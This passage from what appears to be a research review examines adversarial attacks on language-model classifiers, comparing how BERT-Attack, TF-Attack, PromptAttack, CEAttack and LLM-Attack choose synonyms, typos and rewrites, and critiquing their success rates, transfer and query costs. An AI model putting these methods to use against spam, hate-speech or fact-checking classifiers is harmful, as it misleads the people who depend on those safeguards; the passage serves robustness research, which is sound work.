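The directive does stand out, as removing it produces failure rates of 99% or more on translation for every model. But the experiment doesn't separate the instruction from the sample. In the examples that Zheng and colleagues print, the directive contains both the request and the sample, such as the Latin passage in the translation task or the password in the password task. Removing the directive therefore removes the passage too, and a model can't translate a passage it never received. The same problem may affect the five-point effect of synonyms to a lesser degree,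 since some of the swaps may have changed words in a biomedical question instead of the request to check it.

Removing the additional information had a similar effect on one dataset, the password task, where it raised the failure rate to between 77% and 92%, depending on the model. The additional information in that task includes the rules for what makes a password strong.

#### A filter that keeps the strangest text

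The headline rates come from a filtered set of altered prompts. Zheng and colleagues divide each altered prompt's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts its wording, by the original prompt's perplexity, and keep the 20% with the highest ratios.

They present the filter as a way to ensure linguistic plausibility, but high perplexity usually means that text reads less naturally. A fidelity filter would reject many of the prompts that this one selects. They show that the filter raises success rates, including in the control group. When GPT-4o wrote code, synonyms in the directive led to failure in 47.0% of cases before the filter and 62.5% after it. The control rate rose slightly more, from 43.5% to 60.0%.

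The comparison with PromptRobust has a related problem. On the code task, PromptRobust's best rate averaged 36% over the five models, while the synonym edits in ComPerturb's control group averaged 43% even before the filter. An attack that searches for harmful changes should not do worse than edits designed to avoid the important parts of a prompt. The two methods were probably run on different versions of the prompts or scored under different conditions. If so, the 30-point lead that Zheng and colleagues report on this task is weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

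## The cost and reach of BERT-Attack when run directly on LLaMA

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TF-Attack*, measured how well BERT-Attack works when run directly on an open model and how long the search takes, neither of which the AdvGLUE++ figures show. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on IMDB reviews until it classified 96.95% of the test reviews correctly, and then ran BERT-Attack on it. The attack succeeded on about 86% of the reviews, close to its 91% against BERT. But each review took about 19 minutes, compared with half a minute for BERT, and few of the altered reviews misled any other model.

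### Few altered reviews mislead a second model

Each row of the table below is a model that BERT-Attack searched against, and each column is a model that received the altered reviews. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, and those on the diagonal are for direct attacks. CNN and LSTM are small, older types of neural network, and Baichuan is a Chinese large language model.

| Made against | Tested on CNN | Tested on LSTM | Tested on BERT | Tested on LLaMA | Tested on Baichuan | Tested on ChatGPT |
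|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 94.7 | 17.3 | 12.6 | 12.1 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| LSTM | 22.9 | 94.1 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 24.0 | 14.4 |
| BERT | 19.8 | 19.4 | 91.0 | 8.7 | 19.6 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA | 21.7 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 86.1 | 27.2 | 16.2 |
| Baichuan | 21.2 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 16.0 | 89.3 | 14.8 |

The texts made to attack BERT succeeded against LLaMA on only 8.7% of reviews and against ChatGPT on 12.6%. Some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes, since LLaMA misclassifies about 3% of unaltered reviews. Li, Chen and colleagues define success as the decline in a model's performance, but they don't give ChatGPT's accuracy on the original reviews, so readers can't check how many errors the changed words added.

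AdvGLUE includes only texts that misled three surrogate models, whereas this table also includes texts that failed to transfer. The table therefore gives a better idea of what an attacker can expect from an ordinary run of BERT-Attack on a small model.

The attack transfers slightly better when the search runs on LLaMA instead of BERT. The resulting texts were more effective against all four of the other models, but the gain on ChatGPT was only 3.6 points.

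### Why the texts don't transfer

Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in importance scores, which BERT-Attack computes by masking the words of a sentence one at a time and measuring how much the model's confidence falls. A few words score far higher than the rest on BERT, while the scores for the same sentence are nearly equal on LLaMA. The attacks on the two models therefore try words in different orders and end up changing different ones.

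The scores may be flat because LLaMA is already very confident. Suppose masking a word halves the odds of "positive" in two models. If the first starts at a confidence of 0.90, its odds fall from 9 to 4.5 and its confidence falls to 0.82, which gives an importance score of 0.08. If the second starts at 0.999, its odds fall from 999 to about 500, but its confidence only falls to 0.998, which gives a score of 0.001. The second score is about 80 times smaller, even though the odds halved in both models. An attacker could avoid this problem by using the change in log-odds to rank words.

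LLaMA's importance scores differ little between words, but they evidently still help BERT-Attack choose which ones to attack. In another test on LLaMA, the attack succeeded on 84.2% of reviews and changed 9.9% of the words when it followed the scores, compared with 75.3% and 18.4% when it chose words in random order. (The paper reports 84.2% here and 86.1% in the transfer table for what appears to be the same attack.)

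The stopping rule may matter as much as the order. BERT-Attack stops as soon as BERT's label changes, so many altered reviews will be only just over BERT's decision boundary. If BERT rates a review 51% negative, LLaMA may still rate it clearly positive. Li, Chen and colleagues recognise this problem and add random noise to the confidence readings so that the search doesn't always stop at its first success. They don't measure how much of the poor transfer comes from the order and how much from stopping early. Running the search on BERT in the order given by LLaMA's scores would help to separate the two.

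### Nineteen minutes for one review

BERT-Attack calls the victim model once for each word it masks and again for each replacement it tries. On BERT, these calls are fast, and the parts of the attack take similar amounts of time. On LLaMA, scoring the words and testing the replacements take over 80% of the total time. The table gives the average time per IMDB review in seconds. SDM-Attack is a word-substitution attack that uses reinforcement learning to learn the order in which to attack words.

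| Attack | On LLaMA | On BERT |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1,034 | 32 |
| BERT-Attack | 1,126 | 29 |
| SDM-Attack | 983 | 21 |
| TF-Attack | 123 | 14 |

At this speed, altering 1,000 reviews with BERT-Attack takes 13 days on LLaMA and about eight hours on BERT. An attacker has to repeat the search for every new review, whereas a search on an instruction produces one change for a whole dataset.

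The masked versions of a review don't depend on one another, so the victim model could process them in batches. Replacements are harder to test in parallel because the effect of each swap depends on the earlier ones.

### Replacing words in groups

TF-Attack, the remedy that Li, Chen and colleagues propose, uses ChatGPT to sort the words of a review into five levels by their influence on the review's sentiment. For a 215-word review, this ranking takes one call to ChatGPT instead of about 215 calls to LLaMA. The attack then replaces the words within a level in parallel, but it still has to test the resulting texts on LLaMA. It tries more candidates for words in the higher levels, where a replacement is more likely to change the label.

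Sorting the words was too hard for the open models of the time, and LLaMA-2 often failed to return usable levels. The attack succeeded on 80% to 89% of 100 samples with ChatGPT and 71% to 85% with Claude, depending on how the experimenters worded the request.

Besides substituting words, the full version of TF-Attack uses nine kinds of edit that Xu and colleagues used in PromptAttack, including misspellings, extra punctuation, deleted words, a random handle such as "@fasuv3" and a paraphrase by ChatGPT. A small network chooses the mix of edits for each text. In one published example, the attack changes "enamored" to "charmed" and "insufferable" to "indefensible", misspells "creation" as "crekation" and adds "@kjdjq2" at the end. The label flips, but we can't tell from the example which of these changes caused it.

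Li, Chen and colleagues report results for direct attacks on LLaMA with and without the extra edits. The next table shows the averages over six datasets, which cover reviews, news topics and inference. Similarity is the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the original and altered texts.

| Attack on LLaMA | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 79.4% | 11.6% | 0.58 |
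| BERT-Attack | 80.1% | 11.6% | 0.60 |
| TF-Attack, word substitution only | 82.7% | 10.5% | 0.60 |
| TF-Attack with the extra edits | 83.7% | 11.8% | 0.59 |

Sorting words into levels raises the success rate by 2.6 points over BERT-Attack, and the other edits add one more point. The split was almost the same in a separate test on IMDB. Adding only the five levels to BERT-Attack raised its success rate from 84.2% to 86.9%, and the full TF-Attack reached 87.7%. The levels also cut the attack time by a factor of 3.4, so most of the improvement in a direct attack doesn't depend on typos or handles.

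According to its abstract, TF-Attack is up to 20 times faster than earlier attacks. In the timing table, it is about nine times as fast as BERT-Attack on LLaMA and twice as fast on BERT. The speedup on LLaMA still cuts the 13 days to about a day and a half.

#### The gain in transfer is harder to explain

The gains in transfer are much larger. When reviews altered against BERT were given to LLaMA, TF-Attack succeeded on 50.5% of them and BERT-Attack on 8.7%. With ChatGPT, the rates were 35.0% and 12.6%. For these results, the paper doesn't separate the effect of the word substitutions from that of the other edits.

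The extra edits probably account for much of this. Li, Chen and colleagues write that the edits significantly improve transfer and that an attacker could add them to almost any older attack. A paraphrase or a deleted word may disrupt several models at once, while a synonym chosen for its effect on BERT may affect only BERT. A fair comparison would add the same edits to the texts from BERT-Attack. Without that comparison, we can't conclude from the 50.5% that choosing better words to replace solves the transfer problem.

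The transfer figures also conflict with the rest of the paper. Adding the reported gain of 12.4 points to BERT-Attack's 86.1% on LLaMA gives TF-Attack a direct success rate of 98.5% on IMDB. Elsewhere, the paper reports 87.7% and 91.8% for attacks on LLaMA. These differences are too small to account for a 42-point gain in transfer, but they are larger than the gain from sorting the words.

#### What the raters thought

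Ten crowd workers judged 100 texts on which the attack had succeeded, taken from IMDB and MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews. They gave the correct label to 88% of the original IMDB texts and 79% of the altered ones. For MR, the figures were 93% and 87%. On MNLI, the share labelled correctly fell from 96% to 91% for TF-Attack, 86% for TextFooler and 82% for BERT-Attack. On SNLI, all three attacks lowered it from 85% to between 76% and 78%.

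These losses are smaller than the 17 points that Dyrmishi and colleagues found across nine attacks, but Li, Chen and colleagues removed ratings with "large differences" before averaging. Raters are most likely to disagree about texts whose meaning has become unclear, so removing those ratings could hide some invalid examples. If the raters saw the version with misspellings, their ratings are also a poor measure of the synonyms, because readers forgive typos more easily.

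#### Training on the altered texts

Further fine-tuning on altered texts made LLaMA harder to attack but less accurate. On IMDB, the success rate of TF-Attack fell from 86.1% to 70.2%, while accuracy on original reviews fell from 97.2% to 95.5%. The results were much worse on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, where the success rate fell only from 77.1% to 75.3%, while accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.1%. Li, Chen and colleagues describe accuracy as barely affected on all datasets, which isn't true of AG News.

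### Do larger models resist better?

LLaMA differs from BERT in training and design as well as size, so comparing the two reveals little about the effect of size alone. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked several sizes of the same models after fine-tuning them on each task. Their attack replaces words with near neighbours, as TextFooler does, but uses the victim model's gradients to choose both the words to replace and their replacements. The table gives success rates in per cent on film reviews (IMDB and SST-2), sentence pairs that may be paraphrases (MRPC), news topics (AG News) and encyclopaedia categories (DBpedia).

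| Victim | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million parameters | 84.9 | 73.0 | 95.9 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| T5, 770 million | 83.1 | 94.0 | 77.7 | 29.0 | 24.6 |
| T5, 11 billion | 66.0 | 76.7 | 92.0 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| OPT, 125 million | 23.0 | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 13.5 | 15.3 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
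| Llama, 13 billion | 13.0 | 15.7 | 11.9 | 17.7 | 26.6 |

Larger T5 models do much better when sorting articles by topic, but not reliably better on the other tasks. OPT improves only modestly with a hundredfold increase in size, and the larger Llama does no better overall than the smaller one.

Two of the entries for the largest T5 look wrong. The IMDB row matches the one that Yang and colleagues later label Flan-T5, a version trained to follow instructions, and they report a success rate of 47.5% for the ordinary T5. The 15.3% on AG News is 100 minus the accuracy after the attack. The success rate is 8.1% if we count only answers that were right before the attack, as the paper does elsewhere. Both corrections strengthen the case that size helps T5 resist the attack.

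Yang and colleagues conclude that models like OPT and Llama are more robust than T5, which has a separate encoder for reading the input. But BERT-Attack succeeded on over 80% of IMDB reviews against LLaMA-2-7B without access to the model's internals, while their gradient-based attack had full access to the original Llama-7B and succeeded only 13.5% of the time. The two models and their fine-tuning differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. More likely, the gradient method works poorly on OPT and Llama, so its low success rates are weak evidence that these models are robust.

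The same experiments tested some fine-tuning choices. Storing the weights at lower precision and using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, each changed the success rate by no more than two points. The way the model gave its answer mattered more for small models. Using an added classification layer to choose between two labels, instead of producing a word, raised the success rate from 23.0% to 31.5% for OPT-125M but by only 1.4 points for OPT-13B.

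Training on instructions made T5 easier to attack at four of the five sizes tested. But Zhu and colleagues found that altering the instructions did less damage to the chat version of Llama2-7B than to the base version. These results are compatible, because training on instructions may help a model handle a reworded request without helping it judge a review that contains odd synonyms.

#### BERT and Gemma under the original attacks

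Przybyła and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison with the older algorithms in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, which now includes tests on Google's Gemma models from 2024. They fine-tuned BERT and two sizes of Gemma to detect hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours, then ran eight attacks. The table shows the percentage of texts on which four of these attacks changed the model's decision. Each cell lists BERT, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B in that order.

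| Attack | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 96 / 91 / 75 | 70 / 72 / 67 | 77 / 83 / 85 | 44 / 73 / 52 |
| TextFooler | 92 / 70 / 51 | 77 / 63 / 62 | 70 / 65 / 63 | 41 / 44 / 36 |
| PWWS | 82 / 82 / 60 | 75 / 74 / 64 | 69 / 63 / 62 | 38 / 46 / 37 |
| DeepWordBug (typos) | 29 / 31 / 18 | 36 / 19 / 12 | 53 / 9 / 6 | 23 / 15 / 12 |

These rates include any change of decision, even from a wrong answer to a right one, so they aren't comparable with the success rates for LLaMA.

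TextFooler and PWWS changed Gemma 7B's decision less often than BERT's on all four tasks, although the difference for PWWS on rumours is one point. BERT-Attack did so on only two of the four. Typos lost most of their effect on Gemma 7B, as they did on GPT-4 in AdvGLUE, but the synonym attacks still changed its decision on between a third and 85% of texts.

Yet Przybyła and colleagues conclude that classifiers built on newer large models are usually more vulnerable. They base this on a different test, which measures whether an attack can get a model to classify non-credible texts as credible, using only texts the model had originally classified correctly. For each model and task, they take the best attack and score it by how often it succeeds and how similar the text remains to the original. On this measure, Gemma 7B was more vulnerable than BERT on three tasks, by 27% on fact checking. It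 was much less vulnerable on hyperpartisan news, where the best attack scored 0.31 against Gemma 7B and 0.57 against BERT.

If an attacker can try all eight attacks, it is reasonable to worry about the most effective one. But its result is weaker evidence for a general claim about model size, because most of the attacks in the table were less effective against the larger model.

The fact-checking result is harder to interpret because BERT-Attack can change what a text means. When the researchers inspected 20 of its highest-scoring texts per task, all made against a small LSTM network, they found large changes of meaning in five of the fact-checking texts, eight of the rumours, one of the news articles and none of the propaganda texts. In one case, the attack changed a film's release year from 1986 to 1987, which made a true claim false. A good fact checker should change its answer here, but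 the scoring would count that as a successful attack.

Fact checking and rumours are also the two tasks on which BERT-Attack changed Gemma 7B's decision more often than BERT's. Gemma was more accurate than BERT on fact checking before the attack, so some of its changed decisions may be correct answers to the altered claims rather than errors. This explanation is less convincing for rumours, where Gemma was slightly less accurate than BERT before the attack.

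On hyperpartisan news, BERT-Attack used an average of 648 queries per article against BERT and 1,561 against the larger Gemma 7B. PWWS used about 2,070 against both, because it tests the candidates for every word before it decides where to start. On the short propaganda texts, BERT-Attack needed 80 queries for BERT and 87 for Gemma 7B. Attacks on long texts therefore take longer against a larger model, because each query is slower and the search may need more of them.

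#### Other tests, up to 2026

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested basic skills with simple checks, such as whether a model that detects duplicate questions understands synonyms and negation. Larger models generally passed more of these checks, but the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score. They also argue that published success rates exaggerate the power of attacks such as TextFooler and PWWS, which they found easy to thwart.

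A model's training history can affect its vulnerability to word substitution more than its size does. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) tested models of up to 2.7 billion parameters with TextFooler and A2T, a faster word-substitution attack. On a political bias detection task, the attacks' average success rate was 50.0% against BERT-large, 43.0% against GPT-2-large and 35.5% against RoBERTa-large, although GPT-2-large has more than twice as many parameters as either of the others. Training RoBERTa-large on other datasets beforehand raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 71.7% and the attacks' success rate from 35.5% to 47.4%.

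Some recent work still uses much smaller victims. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies TextFooler and BERT-Attack to models with at most 250 million parameters. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, tested a new search on BERT and two older networks. It reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE reduced it to 36.5%. However, it changed 21% of the words and used 133 queries, compared with 14% and 63 for BAE. Doubling the queries adds little time on BERT, but would be a serious drawback on a model where attacking one review already takes 19 minutes. Work on reducing queries continues, and *LBA* (2026) proposes an attack for low query budgets in which the attacker sees only the victim's label, without confidence scores.

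## Asking the model to write its own substitutions

BERT-Attack took about 19 minutes per review on LLaMA because its search for substitutions calls the model many times. PromptAttack, from Xu and colleagues, replaces this search by asking the victim model to rewrite a sample so that the meaning stays the same but the model's own answer changes. The full attack changed 42.54% of GPT-3.5's correct answers. Synonym replacement alone changed only 3.23%, the lowest rate of the nine kinds of edit. This could be because GPT-3.5 is robust to synonyms or because it is bad at choosing the ones that would mislead it. Later tests on other models favour the second explanation.

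### The request, the filter and the nine attempts

The request has three parts. The first gives the sample and its correct label. The second states the aim, a new version that keeps the meaning but falls under a different label. The third specifies one kind of edit and limits the reply to the new text. The attacker then submits that text to the same model as an ordinary sample and checks the answer. In tasks that compare two texts, the model rewrites only one, such as the first question in QQP.

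PromptAttack takes far fewer queries than the older attacks. It needs at most 18 to write and test all nine edits, while TextFooler needed 166 for a one-sentence review. The attacker also doesn't need importance scores, a synonym list or access to the model's probabilities.

However, the attacker gives up the feedback that guided the older searches. In PromptAttack, the model receives no feedback on whether an edit worked, so its synonym edit is a single guess at which words to change and what to replace them with.

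The stated aim also pulls in two directions. If the meaning really stays the same, the correct label does too, so the easiest way to get a different label is to change the meaning. Xu and colleagues use a fidelity filter with two thresholds to catch this:

- Edits to characters or words may change at most 15% of the words. Edits to the whole sentence have no such limit.
- The new text's BERTScore must be at least as high as the average for AdvGLUE's texts on the same task, which is between 0.92 and 0.94.

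A text that fails the filter counts as a failed attempt. The ensemble version of the attack tries all nine edits and keeps the successful text with the highest BERTScore, so it fails only if every edit fails.

### Success by kind of edit

The table gives success rates against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301), averaged over six test sets. The rates include only samples the model answered correctly before the edit. For the last column, the request also included five example edits, each showing a sentence before and after the change.

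| Edit | Request alone | With sample edits |
|---|---|---|
| Misspell up to two words | 10.09% | 10.05% |
| Change up to two letters | 14.60% | 16.58% |
| Add up to two characters at the end | 8.85% | 10.37% |
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 3.23% | 6.76% |
| Delete up to two unimportant words | 5.31% | 8.41% |
| Add up to two neutral words | 9.67% | 13.36% |
| Add a meaningless handle at the end | 13.70% | 15.23% |
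| Paraphrase the sentence | 9.57% | 14.96% |
| Change the sentence structure | 11.75% | 16.99% |
| Ensemble of all nine | 42.54% | 48.34% |

Some successful edits were tiny. Adding ":)" to a sarcastic review changed GPT-3.5's answer from negative to positive. Synonym swaps occasionally worked too. One reviewer complained that the Iditarod, a sled-dog race, lasts for days and that the film "just felt like it did". Changing "just" to "simply" turned GPT-3.5's answer positive, although the complaint was the same.

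Xu and colleagues conclude that sentence-level edits are stronger than character-level or word-level edits. With the sample edits, sentence edits average 15.7%, character edits 12.3% and word edits 9.5%. Without the sample edits, sentence and character edits are nearly equal, at 11.7% and 11.2%.

### Harmless synonyms or badly chosen ones?

When GPT-3.5 chose its own edits, typos worked three to four times as often as synonyms. The ranking was reversed in the AdvGLUE experiment, where synonym swaps found by a search raised GPT-3.5's error rate by 9 to 11 points and TextBugger's typos did not raise it at all. Both results are for the same model, so the way the edits are chosen probably matters.

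The filter may also have lowered the synonym rate, since swapping two words exceeds the 15% limit in any sentence of fewer than 14 words. But misspelled words count toward the limit in the same way, so it doesn't explain why typos did better.

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) ran a more direct test in *Confidence Elicitation*. They gave PromptAttack's synonym request to two newer open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and allowed up to 20 attempts per sample. They also ran three attacks that search a list of synonyms taken from word embeddings.

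TextHoaxer and SSPAttack use only the model's label. They first change many words to flip the answer, then bring the text back towards the original. Formento and colleagues' CEAttack prompts the model for several guesses and its confidence in each, on a scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". It combines these into a score and keeps a swap if the score for the current answer falls. This provides some of the feedback that TextFooler got from probabilities, using only written answers.

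The table gives success rates in per cent. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

| Synonyms chosen by | Llama-3, SST-2 | Llama-3, AG News | Llama-3, StrategyQA | Mistral, SST-2 | Mistral, AG News | Mistral, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.6 | – | 1.2 |
| TextHoaxer | 8.4 | 19.4 | 24.7 | 16.1 | 26.4 | 26.2 |
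| SSPAttack | 9.7 | 26.7 | 29.7 | 14.1 | 20.0 | 31.0 |
| CEAttack | 19.7 | 30.7 | 45.7 | 17.9 | 38.3 | 39.3 |

The searches were more successful in every case. On Llama-3's film reviews, the model's own synonyms and CEAttack both used about 21 or 22 queries per sample, so the number of queries doesn't explain the gap there. In the main experiment, the models ran at a temperature near zero, which makes 20 attempts at the same request almost identical. But at a temperature of 0.7, which allows more variation, the model's own synonyms still succeeded on at most 4.2% of samples, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the gap either.

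Some of the synonyms found by the search are poor, though. CEAttack changed "Injured Heskey to miss England friendly" to "Wound Heskey to senorita England friendly", which still met the minimum sentence similarity of 0.84. Readers could probably still tell that this is sports news. In a hostile film review, changing "persistently useless movies" to "persistently incongruous film" removes the harshest word, so a drop in the model's confidence in the label is partly justified. The StrategyQA rates also come from models that were right only about 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, so many of their correct answers may have been easy to overturn.

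Even if people rejected half of CEAttack's successes, its success rate against Llama-3 on film reviews would be more than four times that of synonyms the model wrote itself. A low success rate for PromptAttack's synonym edit is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand synonym substitution.

### A language model as the thesaurus

Choosing a misleading synonym requires finding a word with the same meaning and knowing which change will affect the victim model's answer. LLM-Attack, introduced by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, uses a language model only to find the synonyms.

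The attack first ranks the words by importance score, as BERT-Attack does. For each important word, it prompts the Chinese language model ChatGLM-Pro for 15 synonyms that fit the sentence. Automatic checks exclude names, pronouns and words of a different part of speech, and the attack then tests the remaining candidates on the victim model.

The attacks targeted BERT, fine-tuned on three review datasets (MR, IMDB and Yelp). The next table gives their success rates, in per cent, on 500 samples from each dataset. TextFooler and BAE appear both with their original settings and with LLM-Attack's stricter checks.

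| Attack | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original | 89.8 | 98.7 | 94.9 |
| TextFooler, stricter checks | 31.4 | 76.0 | 66.2 |
| BAE, original | 59.2 | 67.5 | 58.8 |
| BAE, stricter checks | 16.2 | 36.4 | 21.4 |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5 | 53.7 | 42.3 |

When the same checks were applied to all three, ChatGLM-Pro's synonyms worked better than the words BAE takes from BERT, but not as well as those from TextFooler's embedding list. The texts LLM-Attack made with ChatGLM-Pro's synonyms read much better than those of either other method. Two human evaluators gave the correct label to 90.2% of the original texts, 89.1% of LLM-Attack's, 78.3% of TextFooler's and 77.2% of BAE's. They suspected that a computer had altered 13.0% of LLM-Attack's texts, compared with 56.5% of TextFooler's and 39.1% of BAE's.

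The sample was small. All these percentages fit 92 judgements per attack, which would be 46 texts with two judgements each. If so, the lead over TextFooler in validity is ten judgements. The difference in suspicion is much larger, at 12 judgements against 52.

One example shows the difference in quality. The original review promises that patient viewers will be "rewarded with some fine acting". LLM-Attack changes "rewarded" to "advantaged", which is awkward but keeps the praise. TextFooler writes "recompense with some wondrous acting", which is ungrammatical, and BAE changes "fine" to "bad", which reverses the meaning. (The last two come from the original settings, because both attacks failed on this review under the stricter checks.)

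An attack with better synonyms can still produce fewer valid successes. Multiplying each attack's average success rate by its validity gives about 36 valid successes per 100 correctly classified reviews for LLM-Attack and 45 for TextFooler with the same checks. TextFooler's synonyms are worse, but it changes the label more often. The estimate is rough because the evaluators judged only a few of the texts.

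ChatGLM-Pro could evidently supply valid synonyms when a search determined where to use them. In PromptAttack, GPT-3.5 had to choose both the synonyms and where to use them, without feedback on the results. Running the LLM-Attack search on GPT-3.5, with synonyms also from GPT-3.5, would show how much the lack of a search explains the 3.23% in PromptAttack.

### Nine attempts against one

Xu and colleagues compare the ensemble's 42.54% with 25.51% for AdvGLUE on the same version of GPT-3.5, and conclude that PromptAttack is the stronger test. The advantage depends on nine attempts. The best single edit averaged 14.60%, or 16.99% with sample edits, both well below AdvGLUE's rate. The ensemble also checks each new text on GPT-3.5 and keeps one that works, whereas AdvGLUE's texts are fixed.

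Making nine attempts per sample also raises the chance that a random error is counted as a success. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with its default settings, which allow its answer to the same prompt to vary. If it answered wrongly 2% of the time, submitting the unaltered text nine times would produce at least one "success" on about 17% of samples. Running this test with unaltered text would show how much of the 42.54% comes from the edits.

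The filters also differ. Only PromptAttack's texts had to reach a BERTScore threshold, which was set at AdvGLUE's average, so about half of AdvGLUE's texts would probably have failed it. PromptAttack's filter was stricter in that respect, but its paraphrases, unlike the texts in AdvGLUE++, could change any number of words.

Xu and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, with the same BERTScore threshold for all three collections and no limit on changed words. At a threshold of 0.95 on QNLI, PromptAttack's ensemble with sample edits succeeded on almost 48% of samples, while AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ succeeded on less than 10%. PromptAttack's advantage therefore doesn't come only from a lenient filter, although it still gets nine attempts in this comparison.

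### Why film reviews look so easy to attack

The sample edits helped mostly on SST-2, a set of film reviews. With them, the success rate of changing the sentence structure rose from 17.55% to 48.87% on SST-2 but stayed at 10.6% on average over the other five test sets. The success rate of paraphrasing rose from 10.41% to 39.18% on SST-2 and from 9.4% to 10.1% on the others.

Such rewrites can easily change the opinion a review expresses. One review calls a film "a triple-espresso endurance challenge" with almost nothing of interest. The rewrite says the film "presents an exhilarating triple-espresso endurance challenge" despite its lack of interesting elements. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to positive, and some people might also read the rewrite as positive.

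The rewritten film reviews changed other models' answers about as often. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5's rewrites on ordinary fine-tuned classifiers, again with nine attempts per sample. On film reviews, the attack succeeded on 78% of samples against BERT, 75% against GPT-3.5 itself, and 74% against a version of BERT trained to resist attacks. On the other test sets, the rate against ordinary BERT was between 22% and 33%. The rewrites probably changed the sentiment of many film reviews, since very different models all changed their answers on them.

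The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that a model is especially good at fooling itself. GPT-3.5's texts succeeded against Llama2-7B on 64.9% of samples, while the texts that Llama2-7B wrote for itself succeeded on only 50.8%. Llama2-7B's texts worked on GPT-3.5 at a rate of 38.2%, not far below the 42.5% for GPT-3.5's own. Who wrote the texts seems to matter more than whether the writer was also the victim. (The published rates for texts sent from Llama2-7B to Llama2-13B are identical, to two decimals, to those for Llama2-13B's own texts on all six test sets. One set is presumably a copying error.)

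### Two kinds of examples

The five sample edits raised the ensemble's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 42.54% to 48.34%, but lowered it on Llama2-7B from 50.82% to 40.08%. On Llama2-13B it fell slightly, from 63.20% to 61.80%. The sample edits mainly affected how many successful texts passed the filter. Without the filter, the rate barely changed, going from 59.90% to 59.15% on GPT-3.5 and from 71.73% to 72.63% on Llama2-7B.

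Llama2-7B often copied the layout of the sample edits, returning the old sentence, an arrow and a new sentence. In one case, it changed humour that "falls flat" to humour that "resonates deeply". The filter removed many such texts.

The other kind is the worked example in the task prompt. Zhu and colleagues had found that worked examples reduce the damage from altered instructions, and Xu and colleagues tested them with altered samples. The table averages the success rates of four attacks (AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ and both versions of the ensemble) over prompts with and without worked examples. It leaves out the matched version of MNLI, where the published averages don't agree with the individual figures.

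| Test set | GPT-3.5 without | GPT-3.5 with | Llama2-7B without | Llama2-7B with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 42.8% | 41.9% | 44.5% | 43.8% |
| QQP | 23.8% | 26.2% | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| MNLI-mm | 35.3% | 30.9% | 36.4% | 66.2% |
| RTE | 24.7% | 24.2% | 13.6% | 24.3% |
| QNLI | 27.5% | 30.7% | 4.8% | 56.4% |

Xu and colleagues write in their main text that worked examples make GPT-3.5 more robust, but in their appendix they write that the examples make it less robust on most tasks. The main-text claim is true on MNLI-mm. GPT-3.5's average over these five test sets is the same with and without examples, 30.8%.

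Llama2-7B clearly did worse with worked examples, except on film reviews. Xu and colleagues suspect that the examples confuse a small model. But its 4.8% on QNLI without examples is suspiciously low. A model that answers "yes" to everything gets about half of a balanced two-way test right, and no change of wording can overturn those answers. If Llama2-7B behaved like this without examples, the examples may have made it start attempting the task, so that its answers could be changed. Its accuracy on unaltered samples under each prompt would help settle this.

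### Reruns on newer models

PromptAttack has done far worse against models from 2024. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) ran the ensemble with sample edits on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, without either filter. The attack succeeded on between 0% and 1.15% of samples across five datasets of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false claims. Its unfiltered success rate on GPT-3.5 had been 59.15%.

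Sultana and colleagues conclude that small changes do not easily mislead modern models, but the change of task could account for much of the drop. Every sample in their test was harmful or false, so an attack succeeded only if the model accepted the sample as harmless or true. A misspelling or an extra handle is unlikely to make an advertisement look less like spam, whereas a small change may be enough to alter how a model classifies a lukewarm film review.

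The near-zero rates are also surprising for an attack that includes free paraphrasing. Sultana and colleagues observe, in a test of defences, that paraphrasing often neutralises hateful text. A neutral paraphrase should have changed the model's answer and counted as a success, though not a valid one. The models may have kept the hateful content when asked for a paraphrase, or returned something other than a rewrite. Reading the rewritten texts would show which, and a rerun on GLUE would allow direct comparison with GPT-3.5.

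Synonyms found by search still had some effect on GPT-4o. Formento and colleagues ran CEAttack on the August 2024 version, using about 100 texts per dataset, and the attack changed 14.6% of correct answers on film reviews and 9.2% on news topics. A stronger setting tried up to 50 synonyms per word and ranked words as TextFooler does, by the effect of deleting each one, but used the model's stated confidence instead of a probability. This setting raised the rates to 28.4% and 14.8%, but successful attacks on news articles took an average of 412 queries.

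Reducing the number of queries remains a research goal in 2026. *LBA*, an attack for low query budgets, still searches for synonyms rather than prompting the victim model to supply them.

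## Free-text answers and the effect of how they are scored

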